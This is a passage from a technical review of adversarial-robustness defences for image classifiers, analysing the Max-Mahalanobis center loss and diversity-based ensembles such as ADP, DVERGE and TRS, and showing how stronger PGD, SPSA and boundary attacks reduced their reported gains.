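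Softmax cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits. The cat photograph from the first section had logits of 3, 1 and 0 and a loss of 0.17. Adding 50 to all three leaves the loss unchanged, but doubling them to 6, 2 and 0 cuts it to 0.02. If the biases b are zero, the network can double the logits by doubling the length of z. Lengthening z further keeps lowering the loss, so no finite features minimise it.

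To turn this into a theorem, Pang and colleagues write the logits in a more general form:

hᵢ = −σᵢ‖z − μᵢ‖² + Bᵢ

Here μᵢ is a centre for class i, σᵢ sets how fast the score falls with distance from it, and Bᵢ is a constant. Ordinary softmax is the case in which every σᵢ is 1 and μᵢ is half the class's weight vector. They also simplify the loss by keeping only the highest-scoring wrong class, j. Theorem 1 then says that for a picture of class k with loss C, if σₖ and σⱼ differ,

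SD(z) ∝ Nₖⱼ · pₖⱼ(C) / R^(m−1), with R² = A + ln(e^C − 1) / (σₖ − σⱼ)

Nₖⱼ is the number of training pictures of class k whose highest-scoring wrong class is j, and pₖⱼ is the distribution of their losses. m is the number of features, and A is a constant set by the two classes' centres, σ values and biases. R is the radius of the sphere on which points with loss C lie. If σₖ is smaller than σⱼ, R grows without limit as the loss approaches zero, and the density falls towards zero. If σₖ is larger, R reaches zero while the loss is still positive, so training cannot reduce the loss to zero.

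Theorem 1 supports the charge against softmax less than it first appears to, because it requires σₖ and σⱼ to differ, and in ordinary softmax cross-entropy they are equal. The surfaces of equal loss are then flat planes, and Pang and colleagues can say only that the loss gives no explicit control over density. Even where the theorem applies, the features spread slowly as the loss C falls. R² contains a term proportional to |ln C|, so cutting the loss from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ only doubles that term. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that batch normalisation (layers that rescale the features during training) keeps the features from growing without limit.

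### The Max-Mahalanobis center loss

Their replacement, the Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss, drops softmax from training altogether:

L_MMC = ½‖z − μ_y‖²

where μ_y is a fixed centre for the true class y. The loss is zero when the feature vector sits exactly on its centre, and moving past the centre raises it again. At test time, the network predicts the class with the nearest centre.

The centres all have length r and are spread so that the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. Three centres form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. The construction puts the first centre on the first axis. It then gives each new centre coordinates that produce the required inner product with all earlier ones, and uses one new axis to bring its length up to r. For three classes and r = 1, the centres are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

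The required inner product for L classes is −r²/(L − 1). No arrangement can make the largest inner product between two centres lower than this. The squared length of the sum of all the centres is L·r² plus L(L − 1) times the average inner product between two centres. Since a squared length can't be negative, the average is at least −r²/(L − 1), and the largest is at least the average.

Pang and colleagues used r = 10. For ten classes, the inner product is −100/9 = −11.1, and the squared distance between any two centres is

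100 + 100 + 2 × 11.1 = 222.2

The centres are 14.9 apart, at an angle of 96.4°. A feature vector at its class centre must move at least 7.45 to reach the boundary with another class.

Theorem 2 gives the density for a picture of class k with MMC loss C:

SD(z) ∝ Nₖ · pₖ(C) / C^((m−1)/2)

Nₖ counts all training pictures of the class, and pₖ is the distribution of their losses. Pang and colleagues see two advantages in this, that the density rises steeply as the loss falls and that Nₖ is much larger than Nₖⱼ. ImageNet, for example, has about 1.3 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, or about 1,300 per class but only about 1.3 per ordered pair of classes.

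Neither advantage is as large as the formula suggests. Theorem 1 divides the number of pictures with one particular runner-up class by the volume of a whole shell, including the parts where another class is the runner-up. Some of the difference between Nₖ and Nₖⱼ therefore comes from how the density is calculated.

The steep rise in density depends on how pₖ behaves as C approaches zero. If the features of a class form an ordinary Gaussian cloud around the centre, few points have a loss near zero, because there is so little volume there, and pₖ(C) shrinks as C^((m−2)/2). This cancels the denominator and leaves the density flat near the centre. The cancellation is exact after correcting a small error in the proof, which treats ΔC as the shell's thickness. The thickness is ΔC/√(2C), so the denominator's exponent should be (m − 2)/2. A tighter cloud is denser, but Theorem 2 takes the tightness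 as given through pₖ and doesn't prove that training will achieve it.

### What the earlier losses lacked

MMC combines parts of three earlier losses, including the centre loss, which Wen and colleagues proposed in 2016. The centre loss has the same squared-distance form as MMC, but its centres move during training to follow the features. Used alone, it can be minimised by shrinking all features and centres to zero, so it needs softmax cross-entropy to keep the classes apart. Pang and colleagues argue that combining the two losses forces a compromise that leaves classes neither fully separated nor fully compact.

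The large-margin Gaussian mixture (L-GM) loss, from Wan, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification*, assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with trainable centre and spread. It applies softmax to the distances from the centres, with an extra margin for the true class, and adds a likelihood term meant to pull features towards the assumed mixture. Pang and colleagues object to the softmax part, which falls under Theorem 1, but their analysis leaves out the likelihood term. *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification* (2020), which develops the same approach, also states that the softmax part alone does not necessarily pull features towards the mixture.

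The fixed centres come from Max-Mahalanobis linear discriminant analysis (MMLDA), which Pang, Du and Zhu (2018) proposed in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*. MMLDA still applies softmax to the squared distances, and since the centres have equal lengths, everything cancels except the inner products z · μᵢ. The loss is therefore ordinary softmax cross-entropy with a fixed last layer. With ten classes and r = 10, a feature vector that points in the same direction as its centre but is only a tenth as long has an MMC loss of 40.5 but an MMLDA loss of only 0.0001, so training with MMLDA would barely move it.

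MMLDA also came with a robustness theorem. If the input is a mixture of Gaussians with equal, unit spread, the average distance from an example to the decision boundary between two classes is about half the distance between their centres. The arrangement above makes the smallest of these average distances as large as possible, and for ten classes and r = 10 it is the same 7.45. But Pang, Du and Zhu say that photographs are unlikely to follow such a distribution in pixel space, so they train a network to produce it in feature space. The theorem then gives the distance the features must move to reach the boundary, not the distance the pixels must move.

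### From features back to pixels

The sample-density argument has the same gap. The attacker changes pixels, while density, centres and the distance of 7.45 are all measured in feature space. A tight cluster far from its neighbours protects an image only if small changes to the pixels cause small changes to the features.

The Lipschitz constant of a function measures this as the largest change in output per unit of change in input, which can be thought of as the function's steepest slope. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74. If the image's features are at their centre and the feature map's slope nearby stays below 7.45/1.74, or about 4.3, no such perturbation can change the prediction. The MMC loss has no term for this slope.

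A classifier can have zero MMC loss and still be fragile. Given any classifier that labels every training picture correctly, however fragile it is, we can define each picture's feature vector as the centre of the class the classifier predicts. Every training picture then sits exactly on its class's centre, so the MMC loss is zero and the sample density is infinite, but the classifier is as fragile as before. A real network's features have to change continuously, but they can change steeply enough to come close to this.

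Moving the centres further apart does not help by itself either. Doubling r to 20 doubles the distance that the features must travel, but a network that doubles its features also doubles its slope. (The large distance also affects an attacker's gradients, which matters for the attacks discussed later.) Fixed centres can also make the slope steeper. If an image of a cat and an image of a dog differ by a distance D in pixels and the network sends each to its own centre, the average slope between them is 14.9/D, which is high for images that look alike. Pang and colleagues suggest a variant that places related classes closer together, but leave testing it to future work.

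Adversarial training can close the gap. Suppose the MMC loss is applied to both a picture x and an adversarial version x′. Then

‖z(x) − μ_y‖² + ‖z(x′) − μ_y‖² ≥ ½‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

so lowering the left side also limits how far the perturbation can move the features. Pang and colleagues point this out as an advantage of the squared form. It is a good argument for using MMC within adversarial training, but it gives up the low computational cost that made a new loss attractive.

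### Ordinary networks form tight clusters too

Soon after the MMC paper appeared, *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) gave evidence that softmax cross-entropy also produces compact classes if training goes on long enough. Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of network on seven image data sets and continued after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. The features of each class drew together around their average. Measured from their common midpoint, the class averages moved towards equal lengths and the largest equal angles possible between them, which is the arrangement that MMC imposes from the start. Papyan and colleagues called this "neural collapse" and reported that robustness improved as it progressed.

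Zhou, You and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Losses Created Equal*, proved that cross-entropy and two of its common variants have this same arrangement as their best solution. Earlier work had shown this for squared error. In their proof, they treated the features as free variables and penalised their size. They note that without such a penalty, features under cross-entropy tend to grow without limit, so Pang and colleagues were right about the loss on its own. Standard training usually includes a penalty on the weights, which has a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues left robustness for future work.

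Tight, well-separated clusters are not enough to make a network robust. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, attacked two fully collapsed networks that had been trained on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs (passes through the data). Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 barely disturbed the clusters, but ten steps of PGD within a limit of 8/255 made the networks misclassify all the training pictures. The features moved close to another class's average, differing from it only slightly in direction, rather than into the empty space between clusters. When Su and colleagues aimed each picture at the next class in the list, every attack succeeded.

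In the same study, networks made robust by standard adversarial training showed collapse on both clean and perturbed pictures. TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between the predictions on a picture and on its perturbed version, produced robust networks without collapse, and their features varied about ten times as much within each class. Tight clusters are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness.

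These networks used cross-entropy, so the experiment doesn't rule out that MMC training produces a flatter feature map. Pang and colleagues reported higher accuracy under attack with MMC than with softmax. If that gain is real, density probably doesn't explain it. The clustering also applies only to training pictures, and Su and colleagues confirmed earlier findings that collapse does not carry over to test pictures.

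### Later theory on squared error

MMC is a squared-error loss, and interest in such losses for classification revived in 2020. *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (2020) compared the two losses on 28 tasks without adversarial attacks, and squared error was at least as accurate as cross-entropy on 22 of them.

The most direct theoretical support comes from Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*. Their Theorem 3.3 concerns two classes separated by a gap in input space. With high probability, a network trained with squared error has a decision boundary that stays at least a fixed distance from every possible example of either class. Unlike the density argument, this result concerns inputs. It applies to networks with one very wide hidden layer whose weights barely change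 during training. Hu and colleagues do not give the size of the fixed distance. They also do not prove that cross-entropy lacks this property, so the theorem does not show that squared error is better.

They also say that the guarantee carries over to limits on each pixel, but their inequality for this is wrong. The correct one divides the distance by √d, which makes the distance about 55 times smaller for a CIFAR-10 image.

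Their experiments used targets arranged like the MMC centres, applied to the network's outputs and not to a hidden layer. The figures are percentages of CIFAR-10 test pictures classified correctly after ordinary training:

| Network | Loss | Clean | PGD, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Cross-entropy | 95.15 | 8.81 | 2.74 | 0 | 0 |
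| ResNet-18 | Squared error | 95.04 | 30.53 | 4.10 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Wide ResNet | Cross-entropy | 93.94 | 1.04 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Wide ResNet | Squared error | 95.02 | 37.47 | 5.37 | 7.88 | 0 |

On the wide network at the smaller limit, squared error raises accuracy by 36 points under 100-step PGD but by only 5 under AutoAttack. Most of the apparent gain came from PGD failing to find adversarial examples that exist. At the usual limit of 8/255, none of the gain remains.

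Measurements of how steeply a network's outputs change with its inputs give little reason to expect that replacing cross-entropy would help. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) tracked upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant, the network's maximum slope, during training. For a small network trained with cross-entropy on a simplified version of MNIST, the lower bound rose 63-fold. Khromov and Singh had suspected cross-entropy was the cause, because it can keep falling as outputs grow, but the growth was similar with squared error. In a two-dimensional example, the slope was steepest near the decision boundary, which an attacker tries to push inputs across.

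More recent theory defines robustness directly in input space. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) covers several losses, including squared error. Its constraints come from groups of examples in different classes that perturbations within the limit could make identical, and rearranging features does not change these groups. *Does Order Matter* (2026) links robust generalisation to limits on how smoothly a function can fit noisy data. It measures the worst squared error over all inputs within a given radius, whereas the MMC loss measures the error only at the training picture.

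Hu and colleagues found a more durable benefit when they combined squared error with adversarial training, which searches that radius for adversarial examples. With seven PGD steps per update, a ResNet-18 trained with squared error had 44.76% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 41.88% for one trained with cross-entropy. Their clean accuracy was almost the same.

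## The developers' own attack tests

The theory didn't show whether diverse members or fixed class centres would make a trained network harder to fool, so the case for both depended on experiments. Between 2019 and 2021, the developers all ran much the same experiment. They trained an ordinary network or ensemble and a defended one, attacked both, and compared how many test images each still classified correctly. Most reported large gains.

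### The reported gains

To test ADP, Pang and colleagues trained ensembles of three ResNet-20s, small image classifiers with 20 layers. The baseline was three such networks trained with cross-entropy alone. Their PGD attack took 10 steps, each a tenth of the perturbation limit ε. On CIFAR-10, ADP raised accuracy under this attack from 23.4% to 48.4% at a limit of 0.01 and from 6.6% to 30.4% at 0.02.

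The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, where accuracy at 0.01 rose from 11.7% to 18.3%. ADP's ideal prediction there splits the leftover probability among far more wrong classes, and Pang and colleagues suggested that the resulting small probabilities make training difficult.

Pang and colleagues tested the MMC loss on a single ResNet-32 with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Under 50 steps of untargeted PGD, the MMC network had 24.8% accuracy and the cross-entropy network had 3.6%. On CIFAR-100, their accuracies under the same attack were 21.9% and 7.4%.

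Kariyappa and Qureshi reported no white-box accuracy for GAL, so the white-box figures for it come from two later comparisons, one by Yang and colleagues and one in *TRS*. Both papers retrained GAL and attacked their ensembles with 50 steps of PGD from each of five random starts, with a step size of ε/5.

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent under untargeted PGD. All the ensembles in it have three members.

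| Method | Tested by | Limit | Steps × step size | Baseline | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | Pang and colleagues | 0.01 | 10 × ε/10 | 23.4 | 48.4 |
| ADP | Pang and colleagues | 0.02 | 10 × ε/10 | 6.6 | 30.4 |
| ADP | Yang and colleagues | 0.01 | 50 × ε/5 | 1.1 | 9.3 |
| ADP | Yang and colleagues | 0.02 | 50 × ε/5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| GAL | Yang and colleagues | 0.01 | 50 × ε/5 | 1.1 | 9.3 |
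| GAL | Yang and colleagues | 0.02 | 50 × ε/5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| DVERGE | Yang and colleagues | 0.01 | 50 × ε/5 | 1.1 | 37.4 |
| DVERGE | Yang and colleagues | 0.02 | 50 × ε/5 | 0 | 10.2 |
| DVERGE | Yang and colleagues | 0.03 | 50 × ε/5 | 0 | 2.2 |
| TRS | *TRS* | 0.01 | 50 × ε/5 | 2.1 | 50.5 |
| TRS | *TRS* | 0.02 | 50 × ε/5 | 0.0 | 15.1 |
| MMC | Pang and colleagues | 8/255 (0.031) | 10 × 2/255 | 3.7 | 36.0 |
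| MMC | Pang and colleagues | 8/255 (0.031) | 50 × 2/255 | 3.6 | 24.8 |

The baseline in the TRS rows is AdaBoost, an older method that trains members one after another and gives the stronger ones more weight.

Figures from different papers are not comparable, mainly because the perturbation limits differ. A limit of 0.01 is only about a third of 8/255, and the accuracy of the same three-member DVERGE ensembles falls from 37.4% to 2.2% as the limit rises from 0.01 to 0.03. ADP's 48.4% therefore does not show that it is more robust than MMC, which scored 24.8%. *TRS* gives no white-box PGD results on CIFAR-10 above 0.02 for TRS ensembles without adversarial training, so their accuracy at the usual limit is unknown from that paper.

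ADP and MMC kept their clean accuracy. The ADP ensemble rose from 93.2% to 93.4%, although its members became less accurate individually, and MMC fell from 92.9% to 92.7%. The other three methods lost more: DVERGE fell from 93.9% to 91.3%, GAL from 93.9% to 88.3%, and TRS from 94.1% to 86.7%. The 7.4-point loss for TRS, which *TRS* calls negligible, is nearly as large as the 7.9 points that the wide network of Mądry and colleagues lost through adversarial training.

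Training time followed a similar pattern. Pang and colleagues found that ADP added 11% to the time per epoch for a five-member ensemble, but Yang and colleagues found that it doubled total training time for three members. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, GAL took 7.5 times as long as ordinary training and DVERGE took 10.5 times as long. In the timings reported in *TRS*, a TRS epoch took 3.7 times as long as a DVERGE epoch.

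Yang and colleagues also tested larger ensembles. At a limit of 0.01, DVERGE's accuracy rose from 37.4% with three members to 47.7% with five and 56.5% with eight. Going from three members to eight raised GAL's accuracy from 9.3% to 38.8%, but ADP's only from 9.3% to 12.7%.

The DVERGE figures fit the earlier calculation that M members with gradients at right angles can withstand a perturbation √M times as large as one member can. Going from three members to eight should multiply that limit by √(8/3), or about 1.63, so eight members at 0.0163 should do about as well as three at 0.01. Interpolating between the eight-member results at 0.01 and 0.02 gives 37.4% accuracy, the same as the three-member figure. The corresponding estimate for five members is about 39%. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the three-member ensemble used a different training setting from the others. But it suggests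 that adding members does help, though the benefit grows slowly. At 0.03, the eight-member ensemble had only 10.7% accuracy.

### Which ingredients produced the gains

The developers also ran ablations, in which they removed or changed one part of a method to see how much it contributed. For the ensembles, the ablations suggest a smaller benefit from diversity than the headline results do.

Pang and colleagues tested ADP with the entropy term but without the volume term, which measures disagreement. Accuracy was 43.2% at a limit of 0.01 and 26.8% at 0.02, so the entropy term alone achieved 79% and 85% of the full method's gain. Adding the volume term raised accuracy by only 5.2 and 3.6 points.

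The entropy term has much the same effect as label smoothing, a common technique that trains a single network to be slightly less than fully confident. An ensemble of independently trained, label-smoothed networks would have been a useful control, but the ADP tests didn't include one. The ablation also doesn't fully separate the effect of the entropy term from that of diversity, because ensembles trained with the entropy term alone still ended up much more diverse than the baseline. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the volume term sometimes mattered more. At that attack's strongest setting on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 18.8% for the baseline, 19.2% with entropy alone and 25.6% with both terms.

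With five members instead of three, ADP's accuracy at 0.01 fell from 48.4% to 44.2% while the baseline's rose from 23.4% to 37.4%, so ADP's advantage shrank from 25 points to 6.8. Pang and colleagues presented the five-member result as evidence that the method still works when the number of members doesn't divide the number of wrong classes evenly. ADP does still beat the baseline, but extra members should have helped if disagreement were the main source of its robustness, so the pattern is hard to reconcile with the theory behind the method.

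Nearly all of TRS's benefit came from its penalty on gradient length:

| Version | MNIST, limit 0.15 | CIFAR-10, limit 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient angles only | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient length only | 80.7 | 13.8 |
| Both (full TRS) | 85.1 | 15.1 |

These are accuracies under 50-step PGD. *TRS* also tested a variant that kept the angle term but penalised gradient length only at the training picture, not at the worst point nearby, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 0.02 was 0.5%. This supports the earlier argument that a defence has to control what happens throughout the neighbourhood of a picture. *TRS* didn't test the length penalty on a single network, so it is unclear how much the ensemble contributed.

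DVERGE's white-box accuracy also seems to come partly from stronger individual members. The method normally extracts each member's non-robust features from a randomly chosen layer. When Yang and colleagues fixed the layer instead, white-box accuracy at a limit of 0.01 was 39.3% with features from the first block of layers and 31.0% with features from the last block, compared with 37.4% for random choice. The later layers were better at stopping attacks from transferring between members, but the early layers made each member harder to fool on its own, which Yang and colleagues found surprising.

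One likely explanation is that DVERGE trains on perturbed images, which *TRS* describes as essentially adversarial training. The perturbations were also large. With three members, raising their limit from 0.03 to 0.07 increased white-box accuracy at 0.01 from 22.7% to 40.0%, but ensembles of five or eight members did best with a limit of 0.05.

Pang and colleagues tested a version of MMC that replaced the evenly spread class centres with random points at the same distance from the origin. Under 50-step untargeted PGD, its accuracy was 18.4%, compared with 24.8% for standard MMC and 3.6% for cross-entropy, so the even spacing accounts for about 30% of MMC's gain over cross-entropy. Three earlier losses did worse than either version of MMC. MMLDA, which has the same fixed centres as standard MMC but keeps softmax, reached 9.7%, L-GM reached 4.9% and the centre loss reached 4.3%.

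Pang and colleagues took the random-centre result as evidence that dense features improve robustness. The comparison shows that training on squared distance mattered more than the arrangement of the centres. But changing the loss also changes the gradients available to an attacker, and the ablation can't separate that effect from the effect of density.

### How strong the attacks were

Comparisons like these can show that a defended network withstood a particular attack, at particular settings, better than the baseline did. But the difference between the two accuracies isn't a reliable estimate of the gain in robustness, because both are upper bounds on robust accuracy and a stronger attack may lower one much more than the other.

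The baseline accuracies in the ADP tests were already a reason for doubt. An attack that leaves 23.4% accuracy on an undefended ensemble, at a third of the usual limit, is weak. Ten steps of ε/10 move a pixel value by at most ε in total, which causes two problems:

- **Wasted steps.** If the gradient's sign for a pixel changes during the search, the attack cannot make up the lost ground. Seven steps in one direction and three in the other leave the pixel only 0.4ε from where it started.
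- **Bad starting points.** PGD starts from a random point within the limit, and the permitted range for each pixel is 2ε wide. If the start is uniformly random, half of the pixels begin on the wrong side of their original value and cannot reach the far edge. Even if every step goes in the right direction, the average pixel ends up only three quarters of the way from its original value to the edge.

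This probably explains why removing the random start made the attack stronger at 0.01. Starting from the original picture lowered the baseline's accuracy from 23.4% to 18.5% and ADP's from 48.4% to 46.6%.

Yang and colleagues attacked ADP from five starting points with fifty steps of ε/5, which allow ten times as much movement. ADP's gain over the baseline fell from 25 points to 8.2 at a limit of 0.01, and from 23.8 to 0.4 at 0.02. *TRS* measured 9.0% for ADP at 0.01 with 50 steps, 3.5% with 500 and 2.9% with 1,000, and concluded that the original attack had stopped too early. Tramèr and colleagues also re-tested ADP as one of thirteen defences.

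The different PGD settings are the best explanation for the large drop, because the retrained ADP ensembles in *TRS* seem to be about as robust as the originals. Under similar Carlini–Wagner attacks at two settings, the retrained ensembles had 55.8% and 25.9% accuracy, close to the 54.9% and 25.6% that Pang and colleagues had reported.

A weak attack can also reverse the ranking of defences, so that those with almost no protection against a stronger attack rank higher. Under the one-step FGSM attack with a perturbation limit of 0.02, the version of TRS that controls only gradient angles had 56.1% accuracy, full TRS had 44.2% and ADP had 58.8%. Under 50-step PGD at the same limit, the angle-only version fell to 0.0%, full TRS to 15.1% and ADP to 0.1%.

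The results for DVERGE and TRS were more stable. With one random start and a perturbation size of 0.01, raising the number of steps from 50 to 1,000 lowered the accuracy of a three-member DVERGE ensemble from 42.7% to 41.5%. The same change lowered TRS's accuracy from 50.5% to 50.2%. Auto-PGD left TRS with 48.8% on average over ten runs. Attacks of this type had therefore probably converged. Yang and colleagues themselves described DVERGE's white-box robustness as quite low and said it wasn't the method's main purpose.

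### The tests of MMC

Pang and colleagues tested MMC more carefully than they had tested ADP. They used the usual limit, more steps and several random restarts, and they adapted the attacks to the new loss. Increasing the steps from 10 to 50 reduced accuracy from 36.0% to 24.8%, and they reported no further fall at 100 or 200 steps.

Their untargeted PGD raised the MMC loss itself by pushing the features z away from the centre of the true class, μ_y. But a higher MMC loss doesn't always bring the network closer to a mistake. With the ten centres described earlier, the boundary with another class is at least 7.45 from μ_y, and the loss at its nearest point is ½ × 7.45² = 27.8. If the attack instead moves the features straight outwards from μ_y to 2μ_y, they are 10 away from μ_y and the loss is 50, but μ_y is still the nearest centre, so the prediction is still correct. An attack that follows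 this loss can therefore keep raising it without causing a mistake.

The targeted attacks suggest that this happened in practice. They pulled the features towards the centre of a chosen wrong class, and any misclassification still lowered the measured accuracy. A good untargeted attack should do at least as well, because it can move towards whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. On CIFAR-10 at the usual limit, the untargeted attack did slightly better, leaving 24.8% accuracy against 26.6%. But at 16/255, 50 targeted steps left 13.4% accuracy and 50 untargeted steps left 17.5%. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, the figures were 15.1% and 21.9%. In these last two tests, the untargeted attack missed adversarial examples that the targeted attack found.

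A more direct objective would compare the distances to two centres:

½‖z − μⱼ‖² − ½‖z − μ_y‖²

where j is the closest wrong class. Since the network predicts the nearest centre, this quantity drops below zero exactly when the prediction changes to j. Pang and colleagues wrote down this objective but used it only in the Carlini–Wagner attack, for which they reported the size of the perturbation and not accuracy within a fixed limit. The average Euclidean length needed to cause any mistake was 0.17 for MMC and 0.07 for cross-entropy. For comparison, changing every pixel value by 8/255 has a length of 1.74. The two figures aren't directly equivalent, because a perturbation of length 0.17 could change a few pixels by more than 8/255. Still, an average of 0.17 is hard to square with a quarter of the images surviving at the usual limit.

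Results with a deeper network were mixed. On CIFAR-10, replacing the ResNet-32 with a 110-layer version raised MMC's accuracy under 50-step untargeted PGD from 24.8% to 31.4%. On CIFAR-100, the same change lowered accuracy under the untargeted attack from 21.9% to 16.5% but raised it under the targeted attack from 15.1% to 23.7%. Pang and colleagues concluded that MMC makes better use of deep networks than cross-entropy does, but the lower of the two CIFAR-100 accuracies rose only from 15.1% to 16.5%.

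To check for gradient masking, they also ran SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which estimates the gradient without computing it. SPSA adds a random pattern of small changes to the picture, subtracts the same pattern from the original, and compares the two losses. Averaging over a batch of many patterns gives an estimate of the gradient, and larger batches make it more accurate. The figures are MMC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with ten steps for every attack:

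| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| SPSA, batch of 128 | 57.0 | 69.0 |
| SPSA, batch of 4,096 | 41.0 | 52.0 |
| SPSA, batch of 8,192 | 37.0 | 49.0 |
| White-box PGD | 36.0 | 48.7 |

With the largest batch, SPSA nearly matched white-box PGD. Pang and colleagues took this as evidence that the robustness was real and not due to masked gradients. The match is good evidence that the gradients were computed correctly. But SPSA estimated the gradient of the same MMC loss, so it could follow the same useless directions as PGD. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about whether an attack with a better objective would succeed.

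Results on the undefended cross-entropy baseline also suggest that PGD was missing adversarial examples. SPSA with a batch of only 128 reduced accuracy to 1.2% in ten steps, while untargeted PGD reduced it to 3.6% in 50.

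## Attacks built against particular ensembles

The developers tested their ensembles against attacks they chose themselves, which left open whether an attack designed for a particular ensemble would work better. Since 2017, several groups have designed such attacks against published defences, basing each attack on how the defence combined its parts.

### Combining weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They studied three combinations, all meant to detect adversarial examples as well as to classify pictures:

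- Feature squeezing classifies the original picture, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy. It flags the picture if the three sets of class probabilities differ too much.
- An ensemble of specialists has one classifier for all the classes and many others that each know only some of them. Disagreement among them lowers the system's confidence, which signals a possible attack.
- The third combination joins three detectors that separate research groups had designed. It flags a picture if any one of them does.

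He and colleagues attacked each combination as a single system. For the specialists, they added up the losses of all the classifiers that had to agree on the wrong answer. For the detectors, they treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class in one combined network, then searched for pictures that the network would put in a wrong class among the original ten. All three combinations failed. The table gives the average Euclidean length of the perturbations the attacks needed.

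| Combination | Data set | No defence | Strongest single part | Whole combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | not tested | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not given | 0.18 |

On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing can be at most slightly easier to fool than colour reduction, one of its own parts, although the results suggest a larger gap. A picture that passes the combined check gets nearly the same class probabilities with and without colour reduction, so it would usually fool colour reduction alone. The 0.945 for colour reduction is probably an overestimate from a weaker search, since rounding colours removes the gradient and He and colleagues had to work around that.

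The specialists are the closest of the three to ADP, because they too divide the classes among the members. Each specialist has a counterpart that covers the classes it leaves out, so any target class on MNIST belongs to ten of the twenty specialists. The attacker has to fool those ten and the general classifier. If the eleven gradients were at right angles and each classifier was as hard to fool as an ordinary network, the earlier calculation gives a perturbation √11 (about 3.3) times as long as for one ordinary network. The attack needed one only 1.8 times as long, so the eleven must have shared much of their vulnerability.

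He and colleagues suggested that combining detectors helped so little because adversarial examples transfer between them. Examples made for one detector fooled another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair. But even low transfer between members is weak protection when the attacker can target all of them together. Examples made for the third detector fooled the other two only 21% and 18% of the time, yet an attack on all three at once needed a perturbation only about 60% longer than for an undefended network.

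None of these systems trained its parts jointly to have different weaknesses, as ADP did two years later.

### ADP and an unfinished attack

Tramèr and colleagues chose ADP as one of the strongest-looking ensemble defences of its time. They saw nothing in its training loss that would mask gradients, so they expected ordinary attacks to work if someone ran them properly. The published results gave them several reasons to think that nobody had:

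- Each PGD run took only ten steps of a tenth of the limit.
- An attack called BIM, which is PGD without the random start, often did better than PGD. A random start should cost little once an attack has converged.
- BIM, PGD and a third attack, MIM, are so alike that when one fails the others probably will too. The long list of attacks was therefore less of a test than it seemed.
- At a limit of 0.02, ADP had 30.4% accuracy, which Tramèr and colleagues compared with 27.8% for an adversarially trained model. They thought it unlikely that ADP was really the more robust.

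The last comparison is poor evidence for the suspicion because it mixes two attacks. In Pang and colleagues' results, the adversarially trained model's 27.8% accuracy is under BIM, while ADP's 30.4% is under PGD. The suspicion was still right, because the adversarially trained model scored 32.8% under PGD, higher than ADP.

Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the three-member CIFAR-10 ensemble that Pang and colleagues had released, at a limit of 0.01. They started from the original attack code and changed one thing at a time:

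| Change to the attack | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48 |
| Steps three times as large | 26 |
| 50 steps instead of 10 | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| Three attempts on each picture | 7 |
| Boundary attack on the remaining pictures | 5 |
| Boundary attack repeated a few times | 0 |

The first change had the largest effect, which fits the earlier calculation that ten steps of the original size could not cross the permitted range. Using more than 250 steps made no further difference, so PGD had converged by then, at least from any given starting point.

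The boundary attack, which Brendel and colleagues published in 2019, starts from a picture that the model already misclassifies and moves towards the original. Tramèr and colleagues made these starting pictures by running PGD with a limit of 0.15, fifteen times the real one, which made the ensemble easy to fool. From each of them, the attack followed the border between right and wrong answers towards the original picture until the perturbation was within 0.01. This avoids a problem with PGD, which starts where the ensemble is still right and, for the last few pictures, had no useful gradient to follow there.

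This test used the original weights, so poor retraining cannot explain the result. The result is also consistent with the earlier tests of retrained ADP ensembles.

An accuracy of zero means that every picture tested has an adversarial example within 0.01, about a third of the usual limit. ADP might still make the smallest successful perturbation slightly larger than it is for an undefended ensemble, but a test at one fixed limit can't detect that. Yang and colleagues' figures suggest that any such effect is small, since ADP's lead over the baseline had almost vanished at 0.02.

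### Error-correcting output codes

Verma and Swami proposed a different kind of ensemble in 2019. They gave each class a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, and trained a separate member to predict each digit. The ensemble chooses the class whose codeword is nearest to the members' combined output.

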